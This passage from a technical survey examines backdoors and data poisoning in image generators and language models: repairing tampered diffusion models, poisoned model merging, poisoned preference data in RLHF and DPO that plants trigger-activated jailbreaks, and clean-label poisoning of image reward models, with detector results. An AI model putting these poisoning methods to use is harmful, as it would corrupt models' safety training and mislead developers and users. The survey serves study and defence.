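| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 0% | 100% | 83.4% | 0% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 0% | 83.3% | 83.9% | 0% |
| Textual inversion | 88.7% | 0% | 40.0% | 84.3% | 0% |
| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 0% | – | 70.9% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 0% | 45.0% | 83.0% | 0% |

T2IShield eliminated every backdoor, but clean accuracy and preservation also fell to zero. Either the edits left the models unable to draw anything the prompts requested, or something went wrong in the test. Lin and colleagues don't comment on this. In a separate test on a backdoor that produces a fixed image, T2IShield weakened the attack, but FID rose from 28.8 to 64.6.

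Replacing words with synonyms barely changed clean accuracy but made two of the four tested attacks more successful. The detector TERD achieved the benchmark's best defence result, correctly classifying all the clean and triggered noise from three attacks.

### Retraining the affected steps

The repair method in Backdoor Sentinel, by Wang and colleagues, works even if the model's owner doesn't know which word is the trigger. It requires one flagged prompt, the denoising steps at which the detector detected an abnormality, and a second model that responds normally to that prompt. The owner needs only pictures from this reference model, not its weights.

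A language model first writes 100 longer versions of the flagged prompt, adding scenery or objects but keeping the original wording intact so that the trigger survives. The reference model and the tampered model each draw a picture for every version. The owner then trains the tampered model, only at the noise levels of the abnormal steps, to reduce

L = ‖D(rₜ) − ε‖² + λ · cos(D(rₜ), D(bₜ))

where rₜ is the reference picture with noise ε added, bₜ is the tampered model's picture with the same noise, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The squared error teaches the model to denoise a normal picture even when the prompt contains the trigger. The cosine is high when the model's predictions for the two pictures point in the same direction, so reducing it disrupts the route to the target.

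Training takes about three minutes on one data-centre graphics card. The table shows attack success followed by FID on ordinary prompts, for Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE is an editing method that, like T2IShield, cuts the link between a located word and its effect.

| Attack | Before repair | UCE | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100%, 39.3 | 0.8%, 128.5 | 0%, 43.5 |
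| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100%, 41.2 | 0.1%, 46.7 | 0%, 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8%, 36.3 | 0.6%, 112.4 | 4%, 44.4 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9%, 54.8 | 91.4%, 73.3 | 2%, 35.1 |

Erasing a trigger phrase can remove the attacker's image without restoring the correct one. EvilEdit had made "beautiful dog" mean a zebra. When UCE linked the phrase to an empty prompt, the zebra disappeared but the dog didn't come back. Backdoor Sentinel can restore the dog because its reference pictures show one.

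Backdoor Sentinel's average FID improved slightly, from 42.9 to 42.4, but only because of a large improvement for DreamBooth. Ordinary pictures became somewhat worse for the other three attacks. The model also lost a little of its ability to imitate styles. After the repair, for example, 91% of pictures meant to look like a Van Gogh did, down from 94%.

On SDXL, the repair reduced attack success to between 0% and 5.5%, again with slightly higher FID. Wang and colleagues tested their detector on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium but not the repair, so how well the repair works on newer transformer models is unknown.

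### Backdoors in merged models

People often combine several fine-tuned models into one by averaging their weights. If θ₀ is the base model and θᵢ is a model fine-tuned from it, the merged model is

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ αᵢ · (θᵢ − θ₀)

where the shares αᵢ add up to 1. Averaging two models equally halves the changes that each one made to the base. A backdoor is part of those changes, so it passes into the merged model at half strength. This may be too weak to work, but an attacker can also train a backdoor to survive.

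Zhang and colleagues merged pairs of models in which one or both had a backdoor. Plain averaging left no working backdoor in 10 of 14 cases. In one other case, the backdoor's success rate was 0.2%. In the remaining three, it was 48% to 100%, and all three used BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging. The two merged models with a 100% rate also produced very poor ordinary pictures, with FID above 400, so a user would probably have noticed a problem.

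DiffSafeMerge is meant to weaken a backdoor during model merging, even when the trigger, the target and the tampered source are unknown. It needs all the source models, a trusted copy of the base model and a few clean images. For each block of the network, it removes one source's contribution and measures how the denoiser's predictions change, both on ordinary noisy images and on images with extra patterns added. A contribution gets a higher risk score if it makes the model respond strongly to the patterns and the response is similar at several merging ratios. The score is lower if removing the contribution would harm normal denoising.

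The method then reduces each source's share in each block:

new share = αᵢ · (1 − η · a)

Here a is the risk score and η is the overall strength. A separate limit applies to the total change in each block. DiffSafeMerge returns the removed share to the trusted base because another source might be the tampered one. It tries five settings and uses the strongest one that raises the denoising error on clean images by no more than 2%.

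With DiffSafeMerge, none of the 14 merged models produced the target in tests with three sets of starting noise. Picture quality varied. In one case, FID was 340, compared with 248 for plain averaging, which had stopped the backdoor on its own.

Further tests on one of the BadMerging cases weaken the argument for the risk scores. Reducing every source's share equally also stopped the backdoor and gave a better FID, 51.7 compared with 57.1. Using the trusted base alone also stopped the backdoor and gave a better FID than the risk scores did, even though it discards everything the sources had learned, so FID can't show whether the merged model kept its sources' abilities. The method was also fragile, since using 16 clean images for the risk scores instead of the usual eight brought attack success back to 100%. All the tests used small generators that take no prompt, and Zhang and colleagues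 say the method does not certify complete removal.

### What a clean test proves

Testing a repaired model with only the original trigger can miss a backdoor that is still there. When An and colleagues left L_clean out of Elijah's training, the original trigger stopped producing the attacker's target image after about 20 updates, so a test with that trigger would have measured a success rate of zero. But when they searched for a trigger again, they found a different noise pattern that still produced the target. They added L_clean so that they could train for longer without losing too much quality. Even so, their reported 99% reduction comes from tests with the original triggers.

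A trigger can also fail because of the test settings. BadDiffusion's pictures differed from the target by 0.02 on average with the usual generation procedure, but by 0.36 when Lin and colleagues switched to a faster one, DDIM. The difference was also 0.36 after Elijah's repair, but here nobody had changed the weights. A tester who used only DDIM could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone, and the next user could reactivate it by changing one setting.

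Testing is harder for triggers in prompts, because searching every possible word and phrase is impractical. After their repair, Wang and colleagues repeated the known trigger up to five times in a prompt, and at most about 0.1% of pictures showed the target. This is good evidence that the repair works against that trigger, but little evidence that it works against others. Struppek and colleagues showed that a text encoder can hold 32 separate backdoors, so training on one flagged prompt may leave the other 31 in place.

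A clean test is therefore evidence only that the tested trigger rarely or never works with similar prompts and settings. The number of samples limits how low a success rate the test can detect. Zhang and colleagues found no target pictures among 3,072 triggered samples in each of their CIFAR-10 tests, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.125%. Searching for a new trigger after the repair, trying variations of the old one and using several generation procedures all strengthen the evidence. These checks still can't rule out a trigger that nobody has tried, so an owner who can't accept that risk should rebuild from a trusted copy.

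## Poisoned human preferences: what was learned from language models

An image model built from trusted weights and checked images can still learn unwanted behaviour late in training, when developers tune it on people's ratings. Developers tuned chatbots this way before image generators, so most experiments on poisoned ratings involve language models. The training methods are much the same for both, except that people rate written answers instead of pictures.

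### How a model learns from preferences

RLHF usually begins after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. The reward model then learns to score the chosen output in each preference pair above the rejected one. Its training error for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r is a score and σ, the sigmoid function, turns the difference into a probability that a person would make the recorded choice. Suppose the reward model gives a polite answer a score of 3 and a rude one a score of 1. The table shows what happens if the rater truthfully chose the polite answer, and if an attacker flipped the label.

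| | Correct label | Flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| r_chosen − r_rejected | 2 | −2 |
| Probability of the recorded choice | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Loss | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Strength of the push on the scores | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The flipped pair pushes the scores about seven times as hard as the correct one, and in the wrong direction. But correct pairs normally outnumber flipped ones. If raters compared the same two answers many times and 5% of the labels were wrong, the loss would be lowest when the reward model gave the polite answer a 95% chance of winning, so it would still score that answer higher. A trigger removes this protection, because if every pair with the trigger in its prompt has a flipped label, the reward model can fit all the data by reversing its scores whenever the trigger appears.

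The generator then trains to maximise

average score − β · KL(generator, starting model)

The KL term measures how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the usual algorithm, has the generator produce outputs and makes those that score better than expected more likely. With perfect training, the probability of an output y would end up proportional to

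p_start(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this relationship in reverse. The change in an output's probability since the start of training takes the place of its score, so developers don't need a separate reward model:

loss = −log σ(β · log[p(chosen)/p_start(chosen)] − β · log[p(rejected)/p_start(rejected)])

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69 whether or not the label is correct. Training on a flipped label then directly raises the probability of the worse output relative to the better one.

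Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, generates several outputs for one prompt and compares their scores:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 average 3 and give advantages of about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6, so training makes the last output more likely and the first two less likely. PPO uses an extra network to estimate the expected score, while GRPO uses the group average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the scores can come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct.

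### A universal backdoor

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attack in which a rater tries to make a secret word switch off a chatbot's safety training for any harmful request. The rater adds the word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. The simulation used about 42,500 preference pairs and Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer of two answers higher.

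| Poisoned pairs | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With only 212 poisoned pairs, the reward model favoured the harmful answer more often than not when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall, so a standard test would not reveal the problem. The finished chatbot was much harder to corrupt. After one pass of PPO, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, ten times as many. With a second pass, 3% was enough. It was also enough when the poisoned pairs covered a single harmful topic, but that backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

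### Why a corrupted reward model need not corrupt the generator

A reward model only scores the outputs it receives. During PPO, the attacker can't write the generator's answers or rate them, so the generator must produce the unwanted behaviour by itself before the reward model can reinforce it. A safety-trained chatbot may almost never produce that behaviour.

The KL penalty also limits how much the generator changes. Suppose an unwanted answer starts with a probability of one in a million, β is 0.1, and the corrupted reward model scores this answer 0.5 higher than the alternatives. The formula above multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to only about one in 7,000. A score advantage of 1 would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and raise the probability to about 2%. The accuracy figures in the table don't show this difference, because they measure only which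 answer scores higher, not by how much. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model's wrong preferences became stronger as the poison rate rose.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured both conditions. Their attacker wants a chatbot to mention a company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably, without any trigger. They added poisoned pairs amounting to 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another, and also put poisoned answers into supervised fine-tuning. Instead of PPO, they used a simpler method in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt and trains on the highest-scoring one.

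After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning that the share of top-ranked answers containing the mention the attacker wanted had grown to at least 10%. In 10 of the 12 attacks that sought favourable mentions, the share was at least 95%. Such an attack is powerful but easy to notice, because the chatbot mentions the company even in answers to unrelated questions.

Every attack succeeded when the model already produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning. At that rate, a set of 32 answers has an 82% chance of including at least one with the mention for the reward model to pick, compared with 3% at a rate of 0.1%. With one exception, attacks also failed unless the reward model scored the poisoned answer above the originally preferred one at least 82.8% of the time.

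These results suggest that taking the fine-tuning examples and the preference pairs from different sources could be a defence. When the researchers had a clean reward model rank the poisoned chatbot's answers, the model rarely picked one with the mention the attacker wanted until most of the answers contained it. They did not retrain the chatbot with the clean reward model, so this evidence is indirect.

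An attacker needs to corrupt much less data when the target is behaviour that every model can already produce. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes RankPoison, an attack meant to make a chatbot's answers longer, which costs customers more when they pay by length. It flips 5% of the preference labels, choosing pairs in which the flip favours a much longer answer but has little effect on safety. The reward model then scored the longer of two answers higher in 50% of cases, up from 42%. This only removed its preference for shorter answers, but the average answer still grew by 36%, and 73.1% of answers were longer than the clean model's, compared with 57.1% when the flips were random. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, a change that a small safety test could miss.

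### Poison in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to corrupt, so it might be easier to poison. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) repeated Rando and Tramèr's type of attack with DPO. The backdoor again needed 4% to 5% of the data when they picked the poisoned pairs at random, but 0.5% had a similar effect when they picked the pairs with the most influence on the model. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the Llama 2 model's answers at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison.

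The paper emphasises the lower figure, which applies to an attacker with access to the model. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for two other models, so an attacker who guesses the wrong model loses most of the advantage. Rando and Tramèr had tried a comparable selection against reward models and gained little from it.

Without a trigger, even selected poison had to make up about 25% of the pairs. A rater who can't insert a trigger may therefore need far more poison, which gives developers a reason to prevent raters from editing prompts. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. But fixed prompts don't rule out every backdoor. In a second version of RankPoison, the trigger was an ordinary word that already began many of the questions, and 70% of answers to those questions became longer.

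Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to detect the poisoned pairs. Looking for outliers in the model's internal representations or in the training updates did not separate them from clean pairs. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned ones. Removing those with the lowest loss caught 60% of the poisoned pairs that had been deliberately selected, but few of those chosen at random.

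*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to 22 language models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly trained with DPO. One attack poisoned 3% of the preference pairs to make the model mention a brand or political subject after a trigger. The increase in such mentions, averaged over four subjects, ranged from under 1 to 82 percentage points across models. The other attack poisoned 5% of the pairs to lower the quality of triggered answers. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty scores fell by no more than 12.

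Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average increase in mentions was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model, while in the Yi family the larger model was slightly more resistant. A model that resists one trigger can still be vulnerable to another. Llama 3 8B mentioned one brand only 5.6 points more often when the trigger was an ordinary sentence, but 96.6 points more often when it was a word that didn't fit the conversation.

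*PoisonBench* also fitted a formula to the effect of the poison rate. For Llama 3 8B and the same brand, it is

log f = 143.37 · r − 7.41

where f is how often the brand appears and r is the poison rate. The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but the formula doesn't support this. Raising r from 0 to 0.1% increases f from 0.06% to 0.07%, while a rate of 3% gives about 4.5%. Nor can the formula hold at high rates, since it predicts a frequency above 100% when r exceeds 5.2%.

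Models trained with DPO can also learn a preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes training in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned to make a model criticise AI when a prompt is about AI. The models learned the preference in the poisoned pairs, but it carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. This can happen because the DPO loss depends on the relative probability of two given answers, and the model may be unlikely to write either of them.

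### How many poisoned pairs an attacker needs in theory

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derived limits on the number of pairs an attacker must add to make a model behave in a chosen way. The attacker knows the whole training process and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in feature space. For single answers to single prompts, the limits are roughly

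RLHF: pairs needed ≤ (λ · w² + 2 · n · w) / 0.28

DPO: pairs needed ≥ λ · (d − t)² / 0.28 − n

Here n is the number of clean pairs, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, w is the size of the reward weights that produce the attacker's behaviour, d is the distance between the starting model's weights and the attacker's target, and t is how far the result may be from that target.

Suppose λ is 1, w and d are both 10, and t is close to 0. With no clean data, an attacker needs at most about 360 pairs against RLHF and at least about 360 against DPO. Doubling d quadruples the minimum for DPO. Nika and colleagues conclude that the further the attacker wants to move the model, the better DPO resists compared with RLHF.

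With 1,000 clean pairs, the RLHF limit rises to about 72,000, while the DPO limit falls below zero and becomes uninformative. The RLHF limit is only an upper bound, so the attacker may need far fewer. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison holds only if the target is distant or the clean dataset is small. They consider this realistic because attackers usually want very different behaviour.

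The derivation also assumes simple models and perfect training. A perfectly trained generator finds every output that the reward model scores highly, however rare, so the limits leave out the main obstacle that Rando and Tramèr encountered. This may be why the theory favours DPO while the experiments with random poison found no clear difference. The limits are more useful for showing what makes an attack harder than for setting a safe number of bad ratings.

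### Poison in more than one stage

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when different people tamper with different stages of training, which most of these experiments did not examine. The researchers used one trigger to make Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models obey harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they poisoned a share of the 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse. The table shows the attack success rate after DPO for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

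| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Before preference training, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Clean DPO or PPO reduced that rate almost to zero, but some trace of the backdoor remained, since restoring it in the same models took less poison in the preference pairs. A developer who tests only the finished model could therefore wrongly conclude that preference training had removed the backdoor, and a later round of poisoned ratings could bring it back.

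Sanderson and colleagues treat 0.5% plus 1% as the same amount of poison as 1.5% of the preference pairs. But the two datasets differ in size, so the split attack used about 450 poisoned examples and the other about 640. Splitting the poison was therefore even more efficient than it appears from the percentages. They also argue that each attack looks negligible alone, but this doesn't hold for DPO, where poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs was nearly always enough on its own.

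It fits PPO better. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself, but adding 2% poison to the refusal examples produced a working backdoor in the larger models. The combination failed on the smallest model. Rando and Tramèr had reported success at 5%, but they also included the poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning. They state that their attack works without this step. The newer result raises the possibility that the step helped, although the two studies used different models.

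A clean training stage between two poisoned ones can stop a backdoor from persisting. When Llama 3 went through clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with a poisoned reward model, the backdoor did not return. But poison introduced during DPO survived into PPO.

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their tests because, in the form they describe, a fixed rule scores the outputs. A program that checks a mathematical answer is not trained on human ratings, so poisoned preferences cannot affect its scores. This protection comes from the fixed rule, not GRPO itself, which *DeepSeekMath* used with a learned reward model. No simple rule can determine whether a picture is attractive, and *The Alignment Illusion* describes image generators that combine GRPO with reward models trained on human preferences.

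## Poisoned reward models in image generation

Preference training is now a common last stage for image generators as well as chatbots. In *BADREWARD*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) surveyed current image models and found that the most common methods were DPO and GRPO, which developers also use for language models. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes RLHF with several reward models, each built from its own set of human ratings and covering one quality, such as how well a picture matches its prompt. Every benchmark score in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) rose after this stage, by 1.6 to 6.7 points.

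Some of the ratings come from the public. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about five million votes from Arena, a site where visitors choose between two anonymous pictures. Training with this reward model and several automatic checks raised the open model FLUX.2-dev's Arena rating by 69 points. Developers therefore have a strong reason to collect so many ratings that each one is hard to check.

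### How a correct rating teaches a wrong association

BadReward is a clean-label attack on these ratings. The attacker supplies pictures, which people rate honestly. The reward model still learns something false because it uses different information than the raters do.

Most reward models for images start from a pretrained encoder such as CLIP or BLIP, which turns a picture into a list of numbers. In many of them the encoder is frozen, so training on the ratings changes only a small network that receives these numbers instead of the picture. As with Nightshade, small changes to a picture can change the numbers a lot without changing what a person sees.

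Suppose the attacker wants "old" to produce people with glasses.

| | Picture the rater prefers | Picture the rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater sees | A good portrait of an old man without glasses | A worse portrait of an old man without glasses |
| What the encoder's numbers describe | An old man with glasses | An old man without glasses |

The rater correctly chooses the better portrait, and no poisoned picture visibly contains glasses. From many such pairs, the small network learns to give a high score to numbers describing glasses when the prompt says "old". Later, when the generator draws an old man who does wear glasses, the encoder produces similar numbers and the picture gets a high score.

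DPO has no separate reward model, so the attack works through the generator's own image encoder, which encodes each picture before the denoiser learns from it. The denoiser receives an encoding that resembles one of a picture with glasses, along with a label marking the picture as preferred by people.

### Why online training can amplify a small bias

GRPO trains online, so the generator produces new images throughout training and the reward model scores them. A small bias in the scores can grow for two reasons.

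GRPO can amplify a small bias in a poisoned reward model because it compares pictures within a group and divides by the spread of their scores. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), widely used reward models give nearly identical scores to different pictures for the same prompt, so this division magnifies tiny differences. Suppose four portraits score 0.270, 0.270, 0.270 and 0.272, and only the last one has glasses. Its advantage is 1.73, and would be the same if it had scored 0.470. Real scores also vary for other reasons, which can hide a small bias in any one group, but the bias always points in the same direction, unlike most of the other variation.

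The second reason is that the generator has more chances to learn from the reward for glasses as it produces them more often. If 2% of portraits have glasses, only about 8% of groups of four contain portraits both with and without them, so most groups give the generator no training signal about glasses. At 20%, about 59% of groups contain both. The poisoned reward model stays fixed and keeps favouring glasses as the generator produces more of them.

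GRPO is vulnerable to poisoning whenever its scores come from a model trained on ratings rather than from a fixed rule, because GRPO amplifies whatever that model learned.

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and has no such loop, so the poisoned pairs have to change the generator by themselves. But the generator can learn the target without first drawing it by chance.

### Results on two image generators

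The first version of the BadReward paper tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SD Turbo. A 2026 revision tested two newer models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each with both DPO and GRPO. Its clean data was a public set of 44,900 preference pairs, with images from Flux 2 Pro and 18 other generators. The poison rate was 2%, or roughly 900 pairs in a dataset of this size.

Duan and colleagues first tested the reward models on prompts containing the trigger, counting how often each model scored a picture with the target above one without it.

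| Trigger and target | CLIP-based model, clean | Poisoned | BLIP-based model, clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "traffic accident": blood | 25.8% | 97.6% | 7.8% | 89.8% |
| "attractive lady": dark skin | 43.7% | 96.8% | 35.2% | 98.4% |
| "CEO": bald | 49.2% | 95.3% | 34.9% | 94.5% |
| "fruit": strawberry | 55.5% | 100% | 52.3% | 98.4% |
| "cat": anime style | 45.3% | 91.4% | 38.2% | 88.3% |
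| "old": glasses | 50.8% | 89.8% | 53.9% | 89.1% |

The clean reward models mostly had no strong preference, except that they gave lower scores to images with blood. The poisoned ones scored the target higher in at least 88% of pairs.

The next table shows how often the target appeared in the generators' pictures. Three vision-language models judged each picture, and the target counted as present if at least two models found it.

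| Trigger and target | SDXL, clean | DPO | GRPO | SD 3.5, clean | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "traffic accident": blood | 3.13% | 51.56% | 60.94% | 4.69% | 40.63% | 92.58% |
| "attractive lady": dark skin | 2.34% | 87.50% | 52.38% | 1.56% | 87.50% | 67.58% |
| "CEO": bald | 4.76% | 53.91% | 62.50% | 9.38% | 92.19% | 64.84% |
| "fruit": strawberry | 9.38% | 78.91% | 85.94% | 6.25% | 96.88% | 89.84% |
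| "cat": anime style | 3.91% | 82.81% | 53.13% | 0.00% | 15.62% | 1.95% |
| "old": glasses | 26.56% | 96.88% | 84.38% | 7.81% | 92.19% | 87.50% |

The attack clearly worked in 22 of the 24 cases, with rates as high as 96.88%. DPO gave a higher rate than GRPO in eight of the twelve pairings of model and goal, so the attack doesn't need online amplification to succeed, although amplification helps explain how it works under GRPO.

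Duan and colleagues also compared BadReward with two attacks that poison training images, Nightshade and the bias attack by Naseh and colleagues. They report that BadReward beat the stronger of the two in seven of 12 settings and tied in one, counting whichever of DPO and GRPO did better in each setting. When DPO and GRPO are counted separately, BadReward beat the stronger image attack in only eight of 24 comparisons. Poisoned ratings are therefore a serious alternative to poisoned images, but this experiment doesn't show that they are generally more effective.

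The effect also appeared more slowly under GRPO. With poisoned training images, every target exceeded its normal rate after the first 128 of 768 poisoned samples. With poisoned rewards, the rates rose gradually because a small advantage had to accumulate over many updates.

Ordinary quality tests would miss the attack because averaging over all prompts hides almost all of its effect. Scores for prompt matching and visual appeal changed by no more than 0.6% on general prompts but fell by 3% to 6.3% on prompts with a trigger, where FID also rose by about a fifth.

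### Why the anime cats failed

After GRPO, only 1.95% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's cat pictures had an anime style, compared with 15.62% after DPO. The reward models scored anime cats higher in about nine out of ten pairs, so they were not the cause of these low rates.

Duan and colleagues suggest that the generator almost never drew anything the reward model could reward. The clean model produced no anime cats in 256 pictures. Its sample pictures stayed realistic even when they prompted it directly for flat, two-dimensional anime cats. The generators that had supplied the poisoned pictures drew them easily. SDXL drew anime cats in 3.91% of cases before training, and both methods then succeeded.

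The GRPO training used groups of only four pictures. At the rate SDXL generates anime cats, about 15% of groups would include one. At a rate of one in 1,000, only 0.4% would. But a low starting rate did not always prevent a large increase, since dark skin rose from 1.56% to 67.58% on the same model.

This explanation fits GRPO well but DPO less well, because DPO doesn't depend on what the generator draws. Duan and colleagues argue that DPO can still only shift a model towards pictures that its earlier training supports. The attacks on training images complicate this argument. They produced anime cats in 52% and 63% of pictures on Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the model could evidently learn the style when its training pictures contained it. The clean-label preference pairs contained only ordinary-looking cats, which may have been too weak a signal.

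A biased reward can most easily amplify features that a generator already draws in a few percent of pictures, so these features deserve the closest attention during online training.

### How realistic the assumptions are

BadReward requires the attacker to get pictures in front of raters. This is plausible if a project accepts contributed pictures or downloads a preference dataset from a stranger. It is much harder if the developer generates every picture and pays people only to compare them. Arena lies in between, because voters choose between pictures from more than 100 models and don't upload their own. A dishonest voter could still submit false ratings, but that is a different attack.

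The attacker also has to know the encoder. The first version of the paper said that the attacker knows nothing about the reward model, although its experiments used pictures prepared with CLIP to attack a reward model built on CLIP. The revision explicitly assumes full access to the reward model's encoder or, for DPO, to the generator's. Since many developers use the same few public encoders, an attacker could make a good guess. A private or heavily retrained encoder would probably weaken the attack.

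The claim that raters don't notice anything is based on a small study. Three people judged each of 120 pairs from the clean-label attack and 120 pairs from a simpler version. In the simpler version, the preferred picture openly shows the target and the attacker controls the label.

| | Clean-label pairs | Pairs that show the target |
|---|---|---|
| Raters chose the picture the attacker wanted | 91.67% | 70.83% |
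| Raters flagged the picture as abnormal | 0.83% | 0.00% |
| Range of flags among individual raters | 0.83–7.50% | 0.00–5.00% |

The first result is strong enough to support the main claim, since 110 of 120 pairs received the intended rating. The second is less certain because the published results include no untouched pictures for comparison. One rater flagged nine of the 120 clean-label pictures, which could be a useful warning or an ordinary rate of false alarms. Professional raters who know what to look for might also do better.

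Asking new people to rate suspicious pairs would have exposed fewer than a third of the pairs with visible targets and fewer than a tenth of the clean-label ones (right-hand column). A portrait with glasses is often as good as one without, so an honest rater has no reason to reject it.

### Related work since BadReward

A limited search found no independent replication of BadReward. In the closest later study, *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked vision-language models. They also altered only the pictures in correctly labelled preference pairs, and then trained the models with DPO. In one test, a 2% poisoning rate made a model describe red traffic lights as green in 98% of cases.

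Their results are further evidence of the general danger but raise a question about BadReward's method. Matching an encoder's features, the principle behind BadReward, succeeded in only 1.8% to 12.5% of cases when they tried it. Their own method, which accounts for how each picture would change the model during training, succeeded in 66.5% to 98% of cases on the same tasks. The two studies trained very different kinds of model, so this doesn't contradict BadReward's results, but BadReward's success on image generators may not carry over to other models.

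Jian and Yang also tested the poisoned pictures on models other than the one they were made for, and the rate of wrong answers rose by 12 to 58.5 percentage points. An attacker who guesses the wrong model therefore loses much of the effect, but not necessarily all of it.

### Detectors and output filters

Duan and colleagues tested six ways to find poisoned pairs. Four looked for pictures, or differences between paired pictures, that are unusual in feature space. The other two used a reward model trained on clean data, which should give poisoned pictures low scores because the encoder detects something that isn't in the prompt.

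| What the detector examines | AUROC | Poison found at 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred picture, distance from the average | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Preferred picture, isolation from others | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference within the pair, distance from the average | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference within the pair, isolation from others | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
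| Score of the preferred picture | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Gap between the two scores | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Even the best detector gives little protection. In a set of 50,000 pairs with 1,000 poisoned ones, it would remove 238 poisoned pairs and 2,450 clean ones at the 5% setting, lowering the poison rate only from 2% to about 1.6%. This reduction would probably not help, because in a separate test with the strawberry goal and visible targets, the bias in the scores was largest at 1.5%. The detector may also have had an unfair advantage, because the poisoned pictures came from one generator and the clean ones from 18 others.

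Jian and Yang got similar results with three other feature-space filters. When the filters removed 5% of the data, the best one caught 4.88% of the poison, no better than removing pictures at random. Compressing the pictures as JPEG files worked better on one task, where the attack stayed weak even with more poison, but failed to stop the attack on two others. Compression takes little computation, so it is worth trying, but it is not a reliable defense.

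Filtering the finished pictures helps only when the target is something the filter was built to block. Duan and colleagues ran two filters on 256 pictures for each goal. Q16, which looks for offensive or harmful content, cut the share of pictures with blood from 62.11% to 3.91%. The safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion cut it only to 58.98%. For the other five goals, neither filter lowered the share of pictures with the target by more than 2.73 percentage points. Those goals included strawberries, glasses and bald men, which are harmless and which the filters aren't meant to block.

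Q16 blocked most of the accident pictures that contained blood, but it also blocked 43 of the 97 that did not. In total, it blocked 75% of the accident pictures, and ten of the 64 it let through still contained blood. A service could accept this much blocking for a few dangerous subjects, but users would notice if it refused three quarters of their requests.

Training methods that tolerate bad ratings might do better, but Duan and colleagues discuss them without testing them. They object that most such methods are designed for random mistakes, whereas poisoned pairs all bias the reward model in the same direction. They also point out that erasing a concept from a finished model requires knowing which concept to erase. Testing the reward model can help identify it.

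### What to check in the ratings

The most useful information about a preference pair is who chose its pictures. A trainer should record this along with who wrote the prompt and who rated the result. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters before training, which is sensible but wouldn't stop BadReward, because its raters are honest and attentive.

A trainer who distrusts a data source can often leave it out without much harm to the generator. Ban and colleagues trained generators using reward models trained on different numbers of votes. An automatic judge then compared each generator's pictures with those of the original model.

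| Votes used for the reward model | Comparisons won against the original |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

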